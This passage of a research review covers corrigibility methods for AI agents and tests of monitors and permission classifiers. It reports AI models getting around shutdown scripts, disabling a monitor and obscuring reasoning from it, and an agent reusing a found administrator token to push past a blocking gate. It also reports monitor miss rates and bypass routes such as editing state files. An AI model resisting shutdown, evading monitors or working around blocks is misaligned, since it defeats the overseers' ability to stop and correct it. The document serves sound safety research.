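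The correction also covers only the reward gained or lost through the change of goal. If disabling the button happened to raise car production by 1% in that step, the agent would have a reason to disable it, or to press it if pressing had the same effect. If production stayed the same, the agent would be indifferent, and if it fell by 1%, the agent would leave the button alone. Designers therefore have to ensure that interfering with the button lowers the reward the agent earns from its task. Holtman thinks this is usually easy with a physical button, but a software agent might be able to disable a stop channel with one short command.

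### The dispute over Holtman's claims

The paper's abstract describes a layer that adds corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced" agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, said before reading Holtman's that these were very large claims and that he would be surprised if it fulfilled them. Alex Turner, who had read about six pages, agreed and thought Holtman was discussing something narrower than corrigibility. If designers can identify the event "someone pressed the button" in an agent's model of the world, they can make the agent indifferent to it. But an advanced agent may have no clear way to tell people pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Turner also thinks a corrigible agent should recognise that its own motives may be flawed and defer to people for that reason, which an indifferent agent does not do.

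Holtman replied that Turner's description of the result was broadly correct. He said that he had only claimed a set of formal properties under stated conditions, and that no method can reduce the risk to zero. He wants any press of the stop button to stop the agent, even if a rock causes it, because an accidental stop does less harm than relying on a learned classifier to recognise a genuine press in an emergency. He also said engineers can keep an agent in conditions close to those they tested, for example by confining it to a factory. Turner doubted that people could safely test a very advanced agent or keep its surroundings from changing.

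The two sides disagree less about the theorems than about what the abstract led readers to expect, and Turner said he was not judging the paper's overall contribution. Developers can fairly easily give the office assistant a reliable stop signal. Applying the correction is harder, because a language model does not choose its actions using a reward formula that developers can edit.

### Hudson's free option to refuse

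Hudson first lets the agent refuse any change to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. The agent then has no reason to spend effort disabling the stop channel, so refusal is the only form of resistance left to remove.

Each action now has two parts: a base action a, such as moving north, and a choice to accept or reject updates. Let Q(s, a, reject) be the total future reward that the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes action a in state s and rejects updates. The corrigibility transformation replaces the original reward with

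Q(s, a, reject) + δ if the agent accepts updates, or
Q(s, a, reject) if it rejects them,

where δ is a positive bonus. The new goal is also myopic, meaning that the agent tries to maximise only the reward for its present action. It still takes the future into account, but only through the prediction Q. The reward treats the agent as if it had refused the update even when it accepts.

In Hudson's gridworld, the agent can go directly to its target or first make a detour to disable shutdown requests. With invented values and a bonus of 1, its options compare as follows:

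| Route | Updates | Value under original goal | Value under transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Reject | 100 | 100 |
| Direct | Accept | 40 | 101 |
| Detour to the button | Reject | 95 | 95 |
| Detour to the button | Accept | 95 | 96 |

Under the transformed goal, the best option is to go directly and accept, which is what the designers want.

The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so interrupting the action halfway doesn't reduce the reward. Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal has no reason to avoid such interruptions. The agent also has no incentive to tamper with the reward, because any tampering would happen too late to affect it. Until the first update request arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal.

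These results assume that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that an action has the same effects whichever goal led to it. They also assume that interference has some downside for the agent. Without one, the transformed goal would give the agent no reason to avoid disabling the stop channel, as in Holtman's factory. An extended version discourages the agent from creating helpers that resist correction, but it requires designers to list the actions that create them. Hudson also warns that an agent that accepts updates may do serious damage before anyone requests one, and that whoever controls the update channel could make the agent serve private interests.

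### Testing the transformation

Hudson trained neural networks in a gridworld with two tiles that each shut the agent down 90% of the time, one through an authorised channel and the other through an unauthorised one. Each tile has its own button that disables it. The agent should disable only the unauthorised tile and accept shutdown from the authorised one. The table shows results from 64 training runs per method, with both tiles active at the start.

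| Method | Accepted authorised shutdown | Pressed the button that disables it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9% | 11% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |

The transformed agents accepted shutdown about as often as the tile allowed. Most agents with standard training crossed the tile and refused shutdown. Agents that could not refuse usually disabled the tile.

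In another gridworld, agents earn rewards for picking fruit. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it usually triggers an update that makes the agent pick only ripe fruit. Agents with standard training rejected the update in about 95% of evaluations, while transformed agents accepted it in 95–98%, depending on how common fruit was. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, but the acceptance rate fell to 74% when fruit was scarce. Agents that could not refuse the update learned to avoid supervised fruit. They picked fewer than one supervised fruit per evaluation on average, compared with about eight for standard agents, and picked at least a third fewer ripe fruits.

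Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using only prompts. The models had to write code for 64 problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them to cheat, warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop the code from running if it detected a plan to cheat, and mentioned that obscuring their reasoning could help. When the models could also disable the monitor, they did so on 73% of problems on average. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to obscure their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, although one model, Kimi-K2.5, had made most of those attempts.

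The fall from 73% to 1% may show only that the models followed instructions, because the prompt for the transformed goal told them to act as if they would disable the monitor but not to disable it. The drop in obscured reasoning is more informative, because the prompt did not directly forbid obscuring reasoning. Hudson expects models to learn the goal more robustly if developers apply it during training, but has not tested this on language models.

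### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi argues that a single reward is the wrong starting point. He proves that no agent maximising the discounted sum of one ordinary reward can meet all five requirements in every environment where it could switch itself off, overwrite its own reward or cause disasters that the reward fails to penalise. His alternative combines five objectives in order of priority:

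1. Deference: wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: do not change the chance that the off-switch will work.
3. Truthfulness: make only true statements.
4. Low impact: avoid changes that make other goals easier or harder to achieve than if the agent had done nothing.
5. Usefulness: do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that a lower objective can never outweigh a higher one. If B is the largest possible gain or loss from the task, and c the smallest penalty for a harmful impact, the conditions are

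α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

With B = 1 and c = 0.5, the weights 60, 30, 20, 10 and 1 satisfy all three. Acting without approval changes the deference score from +1 to −1, which reduces the total by 120, while the task can add at most 2. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-step off-switch game is then to wait for approval, preserve the switch, tell the truth and avoid harmful impacts.

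A real agent would have to learn these objectives and would make mistakes. Let ε be the largest error in its estimate of the weighted total, and η the value it loses through imperfect planning. The probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has a harmful impact is at most

C(η + 4ε)

where C is smaller when the weights exceed the required gaps by more. For the weights above, C is about 0.38. If planning is perfect and ε is 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 1.5%.

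However, large weights magnify errors in the individual scores. If each score can be off by 0.001, the total can be off by 0.121, and the bound rises to about 19%. If each score can be off by 0.01, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history. A neural network could be very accurate on average and still give a wrong score in the rare case in which someone tries to shut the agent down.

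The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. It assumes that the agent multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay, and the theorem's conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/11, whatever weights the designer chooses. Even at γ = 0.09, a task of five steps multiplies the error bound by more than 16,000. Hudson's agent is also myopic, but it can use its predictions to plan for the future. Nayebi's theorem offers no such substitute, so it covers only agents that hardly plan ahead.

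An agent that ranks deference first also asks for approval before every action. People may stop reading these requests closely, as many Claude Code users probably did. But Nayebi's proof that the agent benefits people assumes that the person always refuses when refusing is the better choice.

In a longer version of the paper, Nayebi suggests ways to measure each objective in a language model, such as scoring truthfulness by checking the model's statements against retrieved facts. The published version states that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. It also proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

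### Comparing the guarantees

Carey and Everitt define a standard called shutdown instructability, which makes it easier to compare these methods. It has three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever a person orders it to.
- Vigilance: the person gives that order whenever, given what they know, stopping the agent is better than letting it continue.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does not leave people worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

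Together, these guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Whenever stopping is better, the person orders a stop and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping is not harmful.

Without the caution condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The office assistant might keep the only copy of the client list, so that even a vigilant manager would hesitate to stop it. The three conditions still allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. This agent meets the conditions because the overall result is good.

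| Method | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Only if the agent's earlier actions leave shutdown possible | Assumed | Assumed |
| Causal indifference | Yes, if obedience is possible at all | Assumed | Assumed |
| Hudson's transformation | Yes, through authorised channels | Left to the original goal | Left to the original goal |
| Nayebi's objectives | Yes, within the error bound | Assumed | Assumed |
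| Constrained optimisation | Required | Required | Required |

Carey and Everitt's own proposal is constrained optimisation, in which the agent maximises its reward but considers only policies that meet all three conditions. To check vigilance and caution, however, the agent has to know what people value, and designers who could specify that would have much less need for a corrigible agent. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this problem and suggest approximations, such as penalising irreversible effects to encourage caution. None of the other methods ensures by itself that the manager knows enough to give the right order.

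### Thornley's same-length comparisons

As Hudson describes Thornley's proposal, the agent compares only histories of the same length. It may prefer one long history to another, but it has no preference between a long history and a short one, so it won't give anything up to turn a short history into a long one.

In the office example, the short history ends when the manager stops the mailing after 100 emails, and the long one ends after all 200. Suppose the assistant could block the manager's messages, but doing so would take the time needed to send one email. It would then send 99 emails instead of 100 in the short history and 199 instead of 200 in the long one. Blocking is worse at both lengths, so the assistant rejects it, even though blocking would make the long history more likely.

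Hudson, who is proposing a rival method, raises two objections. First, the agent may perform worse. For example, an assistant that runs on a laptop might not plug the laptop in, because the only benefit would be a longer history. The second objection applies when stop orders occasionally fail. When the agent compares histories in which it keeps running after an order, it treats its survival as certain, however unlikely it is. If stop orders work 999 times in 1,000, the assistant may still plan for the one case in which it keeps running, when it should be preparing to stop.

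### Combining an objective with an evaluator

These objectives are meant to produce an incentive effect. A runtime evaluator produces a blocking effect, which does not depend on whether training gave the agent the intended objective. But an evaluator that enforced every stop order and checked nothing else could lead an agent to resist in other ways, as the ban on refusal did in Hudson's gridworlds.

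An evaluator can supply some of what these objectives lack. Holtman's and Hudson's objectives both require interference to have a downside for the agent, and an evaluator that reliably blocks interference provides one, because each attempt wastes the agent's time. An evaluator can also stop the office assistant from starting a script that ignores stop orders, which utility indifference would allow, and prevent harm that nobody has yet tried to stop. In Hudson's language-model test, the models with the transformed goal still cheated on 92% of problems, as their prompts told them to, but the monitor detected nearly all of the cheating.

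The right objective can also compensate for gaps in an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator misses 2% of attempts to disable a monitor. If the agent makes an attempt in 73% of runs, about 1.5% of runs end with the monitor disabled. If it makes an attempt in only 1% of runs, the figure falls to 0.02%, assuming the remaining attempts are no harder to detect. An agent with no reason to interfere also won't search for ways to bypass the evaluator, which can't block actions it never receives.

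Designers have to decide whether the objective covers the evaluator's verdicts as well as stop orders. A utility-indifferent assistant loses nothing when the manager stops the mailing, but it still loses the value of every email the evaluator blocks. It therefore has a reason to weaken the evaluator, but not to interfere with the off-switch. The designers could compensate it for blocked emails too, but then it would have no reason to stop proposing harmful ones. It would behave much like the Q-learning agents that left their off-switch alone but kept trying to exploit a flawed reward.

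An evaluator that enforced every shutdown request could undo Hudson's transformation, because the agent might learn that refusal never works. The predicted value of going directly while refusing would then fall from 100 to 40, and the detour to the disabling button would become the best option. To prevent this, developers would have to base the agent's predictions on cases in which refusal succeeds, perhaps by allowing some refusals in a simulator. Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible learners also need some interruptions to fail during training.

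A runtime evaluator can also help with vigilance, which most of these methods assume. If the assistant's objective gives it no reason to report that half the clients have complained about the mailing, the evaluator could pause the next email and show the complaints to the manager. She could then decide whether to stop the mailing, and an assistant with a suitable objective would have no reason to resist.

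## What tests of language-model agents show

Tests of runtime evaluators usually count how many unwanted actions get through. An evaluator can do very well on such a test even if the agent it monitors resists every correction, so researchers need a separate test of whether agents accept being stopped.

Two rates describe how well an evaluator separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. The missed-action rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Neither rate means much alone, because an evaluator that blocks everything misses no dangerous actions but also blocks every harmless one. An evaluator that blocked 30% of actions at random would miss 70% of the dangerous ones and block 30% of the harmless ones. The two rates add up to 100% for any evaluator that blocks at random, so a useful evaluator needs a total well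 below that.

### Claude Code's auto mode

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. The first gives an immediate yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. According to Anthropic, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless tool calls. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

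Anthropic has since compared the classifier with paid testers. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks where the user had not made clear how much the agent was allowed to do. A dash in the table means no rate is available.

| Actions tested | Tested by | Number | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Anthropic | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
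| Real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted | Anthropic | 52 | 17% | – |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Dangerous commands also shown to paid testers | Anthropic | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Actions under unclear permission | Ji and colleagues | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

In Anthropic's data from real use, the two rates add up to about 17%, far better than chance. But the missed-action rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

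Even with so few false alarms, most blocks may be mistaken. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400, so roughly five blocks in six would be wrong. By the earlier comparison, a cooperative agent should still defer if a dangerous action does more than about five times as much harm as a harmless one does good. Deleting a company's live database easily meets that condition. The case for deferring is stronger still because Claude Code usually only has to retry after a wrongful block.

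Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. In one example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the version on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

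This weakness is a problem for an evaluator meant to protect correction, because it has to identify what an authorised person has approved. An evaluator can also obstruct a correction by blocking too much. Anthropic describes a user who said "cancel my job", after which the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode blocks such a deletion because the job might belong to someone else. The block is sensible, but the user had given a stop order, and the user's job keeps running until someone identifies it.

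### When permission is unclear

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts for tasks in software deployment and server administration. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which resources the agent could touch, how much it could affect, or how much risk was acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 160 of these reached the classifier.

On those 160, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it separated them no better than random blocking would have.

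The other 93 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. If these are included, 81.0% of the dangerous actions got through. The rate was highest, at 92.9%, in tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files. When the agents didn't have the command-line tool they expected, they often edited the underlying state files instead, which had the same effect without passing through the classifier.

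Ji and colleagues say that their results do not contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. They chose cases that would be hard for any reviewer, and most ordinary requests are probably clearer. But people often give unclear instructions when they change their minds partway through a job, which is when correction matters most.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since that test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The missed-action rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a set it had not. Giving the classifier its own evidence apparently helped, but the attacks were deliberately malicious,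 so the result does not show whether it now handles unclear permission better.

### Comparing the classifier with people

Auto mode does a job that users used to do, so its error rate can be compared with theirs. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

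The testers refused 137 (15%) of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that it allowed. People and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, much as language models share errors with each other. A person clicking through prompts would add little as a second check.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than ordinary users. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this study. The comparison still shows that "ask a person" is a weak verdict if the person receives dozens of similar questions.

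Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. An evaluator may therefore get better answers by referring doubtful plans to a person than by referring doubtful commands.

Anthropic also used a language model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm in all sessions.

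### How much of the result belongs to the evaluator

A low rate of harm may come from a good evaluator or from an agent that seldom proposes anything harmful. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested agents with and without their evaluators. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. In each scenario, the agent read material containing hidden instructions, such as to send private data to a stranger.

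Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the company's Codex programming agent, succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time when Codex's automatic reviewer checked its actions, a rate about two-thirds lower. Against Anthropic's recent models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded without an evaluator, and none succeeded against the three models tested with auto mode. Since so few attacks succeeded without auto mode, its perfect score is little evidence of how good the classifier is. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test, which could change the Codex figures.

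Google uses a similar evaluator for the AI agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a planning model proposes an action and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives a description of the action but none of the unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can return control to the user after repeated failures.

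Anthropic also removes from its classifier's input the agent's own explanations, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of the agent's tool calls, which might contain hidden instructions. But if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a database or made it up. Chrome's critic also has less context because its input is limited.

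Parker gives no missed-action or false-alarm rate for the critic. Google attacks the agent with automatically generated malicious websites and uses the attacks' success rate to judge changes to the software, but the article does not include the results. The article also says that users can see each step in a work log and can pause the agent, take over or stop the task at any time, which makes the system easier to correct without depending on the critic.

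### Gates that raised task success

Blocking usually makes an agent less useful. ProbGuard's halts, for example, made a household robot much safer but left most of its tasks unfinished. But Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that blocking made a customer-service agent for a simulated airline more useful.

Reddy and colleagues' agent, which ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini, had a written policy to follow. The booking software did not enforce the policy, so it would cancel a non-refundable ticket if the agent submitted a valid request. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. The researchers added four short programs, called gates, that compared each proposed change with the policy and the current database. If a gate rejected a change, the agent received the reason and could try something else.

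| Test | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 250 runs | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 750 new runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 runs | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The benchmark counts a run as a success only if the database ends in the right state. A forbidden cancellation usually makes the run fail, so blocking it gives the agent another chance. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate blocked something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks with gates, compared with 8% without them.

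The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues audited their candidate gates and found that the cancellation gate had blocked 161 changes, all correctly, while the baggage gate had blocked 42, only two of them correctly. A developer who looked only at the overall success rate would have kept the baggage gate, although removing it improved the results.

A gate that reads the database can also stop an agent from acting on a customer's false claims. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while versions without them did so in at most one run out of 16.

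Reddy and colleagues limit their claim to tools that do not enforce the rules themselves. In a simulated shop whose software already rejected forbidden changes, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. They wrote and tested the gates on the same set of airline tasks, and they did not repeat the GPT-5.2 test. Some of the improvement they reported may come from the gates' explanations rather than from the blocks.

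Their software also allows an action if a gate crashes. This prevents faulty gates from interrupting harmless work, but it violates one of Ferrando's conditions for a guarantee, that an action must not go ahead when the gate returns no verdict. An evaluator meant to enforce stop orders should block the action if a gate crashes.

### Robots

Some of the clearest comparisons of agents with and without an evaluator come from robots. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested an evaluator called RoboGuard on a mobile robot whose plans came from GPT-4o. RoboGuard starts with three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A second language model, which never receives the user's messages, uses these rules and the robot's current map to write constraints in temporal logic. Ordinary software then checks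 the robot's plan against the constraints and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them.

In one test, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, the second model added a constraint against driving into that person, and the software blocked the plan.

The attacks used automatically generated prompts designed to get around GPT-4o's own refusals. RoboGuard cut their success rate in simulation from 92.3% to 2.3%, or to 5.2% when the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal state. On the real robot, the rate fell from 100% to zero across 35 harmful requests. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks, so there were no false alarms. Both samples are small enough that an actual missed-action rate of 8%, or an actual false-alarm rate of 25%, could produce the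 same results by chance.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the software always enforces the constraints it receives, so the failures came from constraints that the second model wrote badly or left out. In some tests, that model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step before writing the constraints, the share of attacks that succeeded in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

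RoboGuard does not change the planner, which presumably kept proposing harmful plans at about the same rate. The result therefore comes almost entirely from blocking those plans.

Checking a plan in advance can't catch problems that develop while a robot carries it out. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, added continuous monitoring and a way for people to take over. In 1,000 simulated trials, their system blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, the share of runs that continued unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%. Methods that only checked plans beforehand, including one modelled on RoboGuard, were about as good at blocking unauthorised actions but detected none of these later problems. A stop order can also arrive during an action, so a system that only checks proposed actions may have to finish the current one before it can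 stop.

### A monitor that did worse than chance

A monitor can appear useful simply because it blocks a lot. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a monitor that withheld an agent's answer if the agent had made a second tool error or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned.

On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor reduced the share of wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%, as scored by simple text matching. But it withheld a third of all answers, and withholding the same number at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%. So only about four of the 23 percentage points came from choosing which answers to withhold.

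Even that small advantage disappeared when Gurram checked the answers properly, by recalculating what the tools should have returned. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of the 475 tasks that allowed this check. The agent without a monitor had got 100 of those 186 wrong, whereas a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. The monitor's missed-action rate was about 70% and its false-alarm rate about 60%, which add up to 130%.

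Some of this may be chance, since two identical runs of the agent differed on about 15% of tasks. But the rule about numbers was also clearly faulty, because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor reduced false answers in every model that used tools.

The monitor also did not detect calls that were valid but wrong. Gurram changed one detail in the agent's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester. The altered calls ran normally, so the tool-error rule triggered in only 3.2% of these runs, compared with 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without the change. An evaluator for the office assistant would have the same weakness if it checked that each email address was valid but not that it belonged to the right client.

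Gurram's comparison with random blocking is easy to apply to other evaluators if both of their error rates are reported. Auto mode does far better than random blocking on Anthropic's data but not on Ji and colleagues' tasks. Parker's article doesn't give people outside Google enough information to make the comparison for Chrome's critic.

### Do models accept being shut down?

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research directly tested whether agents accept a shutdown, which none of the results so far measure. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes and disputes their experiment. Language models answered a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

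Schlatter and colleagues concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* grants that the finding suggests this may already be happening. But the results varied between models, and the paper argues that most of the results for twelve of them could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

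The paper also separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Some leading systems today resist shutdown in some situations.
- Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
- Without such intervention, some of those systems will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

The experiment is most relevant to the first claim. It shows that a model will sometimes get around a shutdown script and keep answering questions for a few more minutes, but not what the model would do if the consequences were disastrous. The paper also says it is unclear whether resisting shutdown would always be undesirable.

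Another difficulty is that the models may have had conflicting instructions. If a model is supposed to answer a set of questions and then learns that a script will interrupt it, it has to decide which takes priority. It may treat the script as an obstacle to the task, much as a programming agent works around a broken tool. In that case, the model would be confused about what people wanted rather than determined to keep running.

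Researchers can test whether confusion about priorities explains the resistance by telling the models plainly that the shutdown takes priority and why. If the resistance disappears, confusion was probably the cause, but it doesn't explain the behavior of any model that still gets around the shutdown script. Prompts can have a large effect. Hudson found that changing the instructions nearly stopped models from disabling a monitor.

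Ignoring a stop order can be harmful even if the agent has only misunderstood its priorities. If the office assistant ignores the manager's stop order because it thinks finishing the mailing matters more, the remaining clients still receive their emails. The remedy depends on the cause, since clearer instructions could correct a misunderstanding, while a learned tendency to keep working would probably need further training.

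### What agents do after a block

An agent's response to a blocked action gives some indirect evidence about whether it accepts correction. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares programming agents that had only written rules with agents whose actions also had to pass through a gate. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps, and no agent behind it crossed a boundary. Agents with no gate and a neutral instruction file crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

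The agents seldom tried to cross a boundary in either condition, and the gate stopped those that did. Both proportions are about 6%, but this is not enough to show that the gate left the agents' inclinations unchanged, because one is a share of steps and the other a share of runs, the instructions differed, and the numbers are tiny.

In one run, the agent OpenCode, using a DeepSeek model, tried to clear a lock through an administrator's function. The gate blocked the attempt and identified itself as a gate against destructive operations. The agent then tried other credentials, including an administrator's token it had found in a backup file, and the gate blocked it seven times in all. In its final message, the agent openly reported what it had tried.

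The block worked, but the agent treated it as an access problem to solve. A corrigible agent would have stopped after the first refusal and asked. But the agent did not hide its attempts, and honesty towards the people in charge is part of Soares and colleagues' looser definition of corrigibility. A single score for "resistance" would not separate persistence from concealment.

Refusals can also leave an agent stuck. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts because it never found a plan that the policy allowed. The agent did no damage, but it showed no sign of accepting the reason for the block.

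When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it sends Claude a message with an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith and not look for a way around it. Anthropic gives no figure for how often Claude looks for one anyway. That figure would be a better measure of Claude's willingness to accept correction than the classifier's error rates are.

### The comparison that these tests leave out

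None of these experiments tests how the same agent responds to a shutdown order both with and without a runtime evaluator, so they can't show whether adding one makes the agent more willing to stop.

Such an experiment would have to record both what the agent proposes and what the system carries out. Suppose developers run the office assistant 200 times without an evaluator and 200 times with one, and the manager stops every mailing after 100 emails. The table shows two invented results for the runs with an evaluator.

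| Runs out of 200 | No evaluator | Evaluator, result A | Evaluator, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant proposes another email | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| System sends another email | 40 | 1 | 0 |

In result A, the assistant is as inclined to continue as before, but the evaluator blocks nearly all of its attempts. In result B, the assistant itself behaves differently. Both results look like a success if the developers count only the emails sent. They should score each run at the assistant's first proposal after the stop order, because a refusal from the evaluator may affect what the assistant does next.

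The assistant may have produced Result B because it came to accept stop orders, or because it learned that continuing is pointless while the evaluator is on. To find out which, the developers could tell the assistant that the evaluator is off, while leaving it on so that no client receives an unwanted email. If the assistant goes back to proposing another email in about 40 of 200 runs, it was only avoiding blocks.
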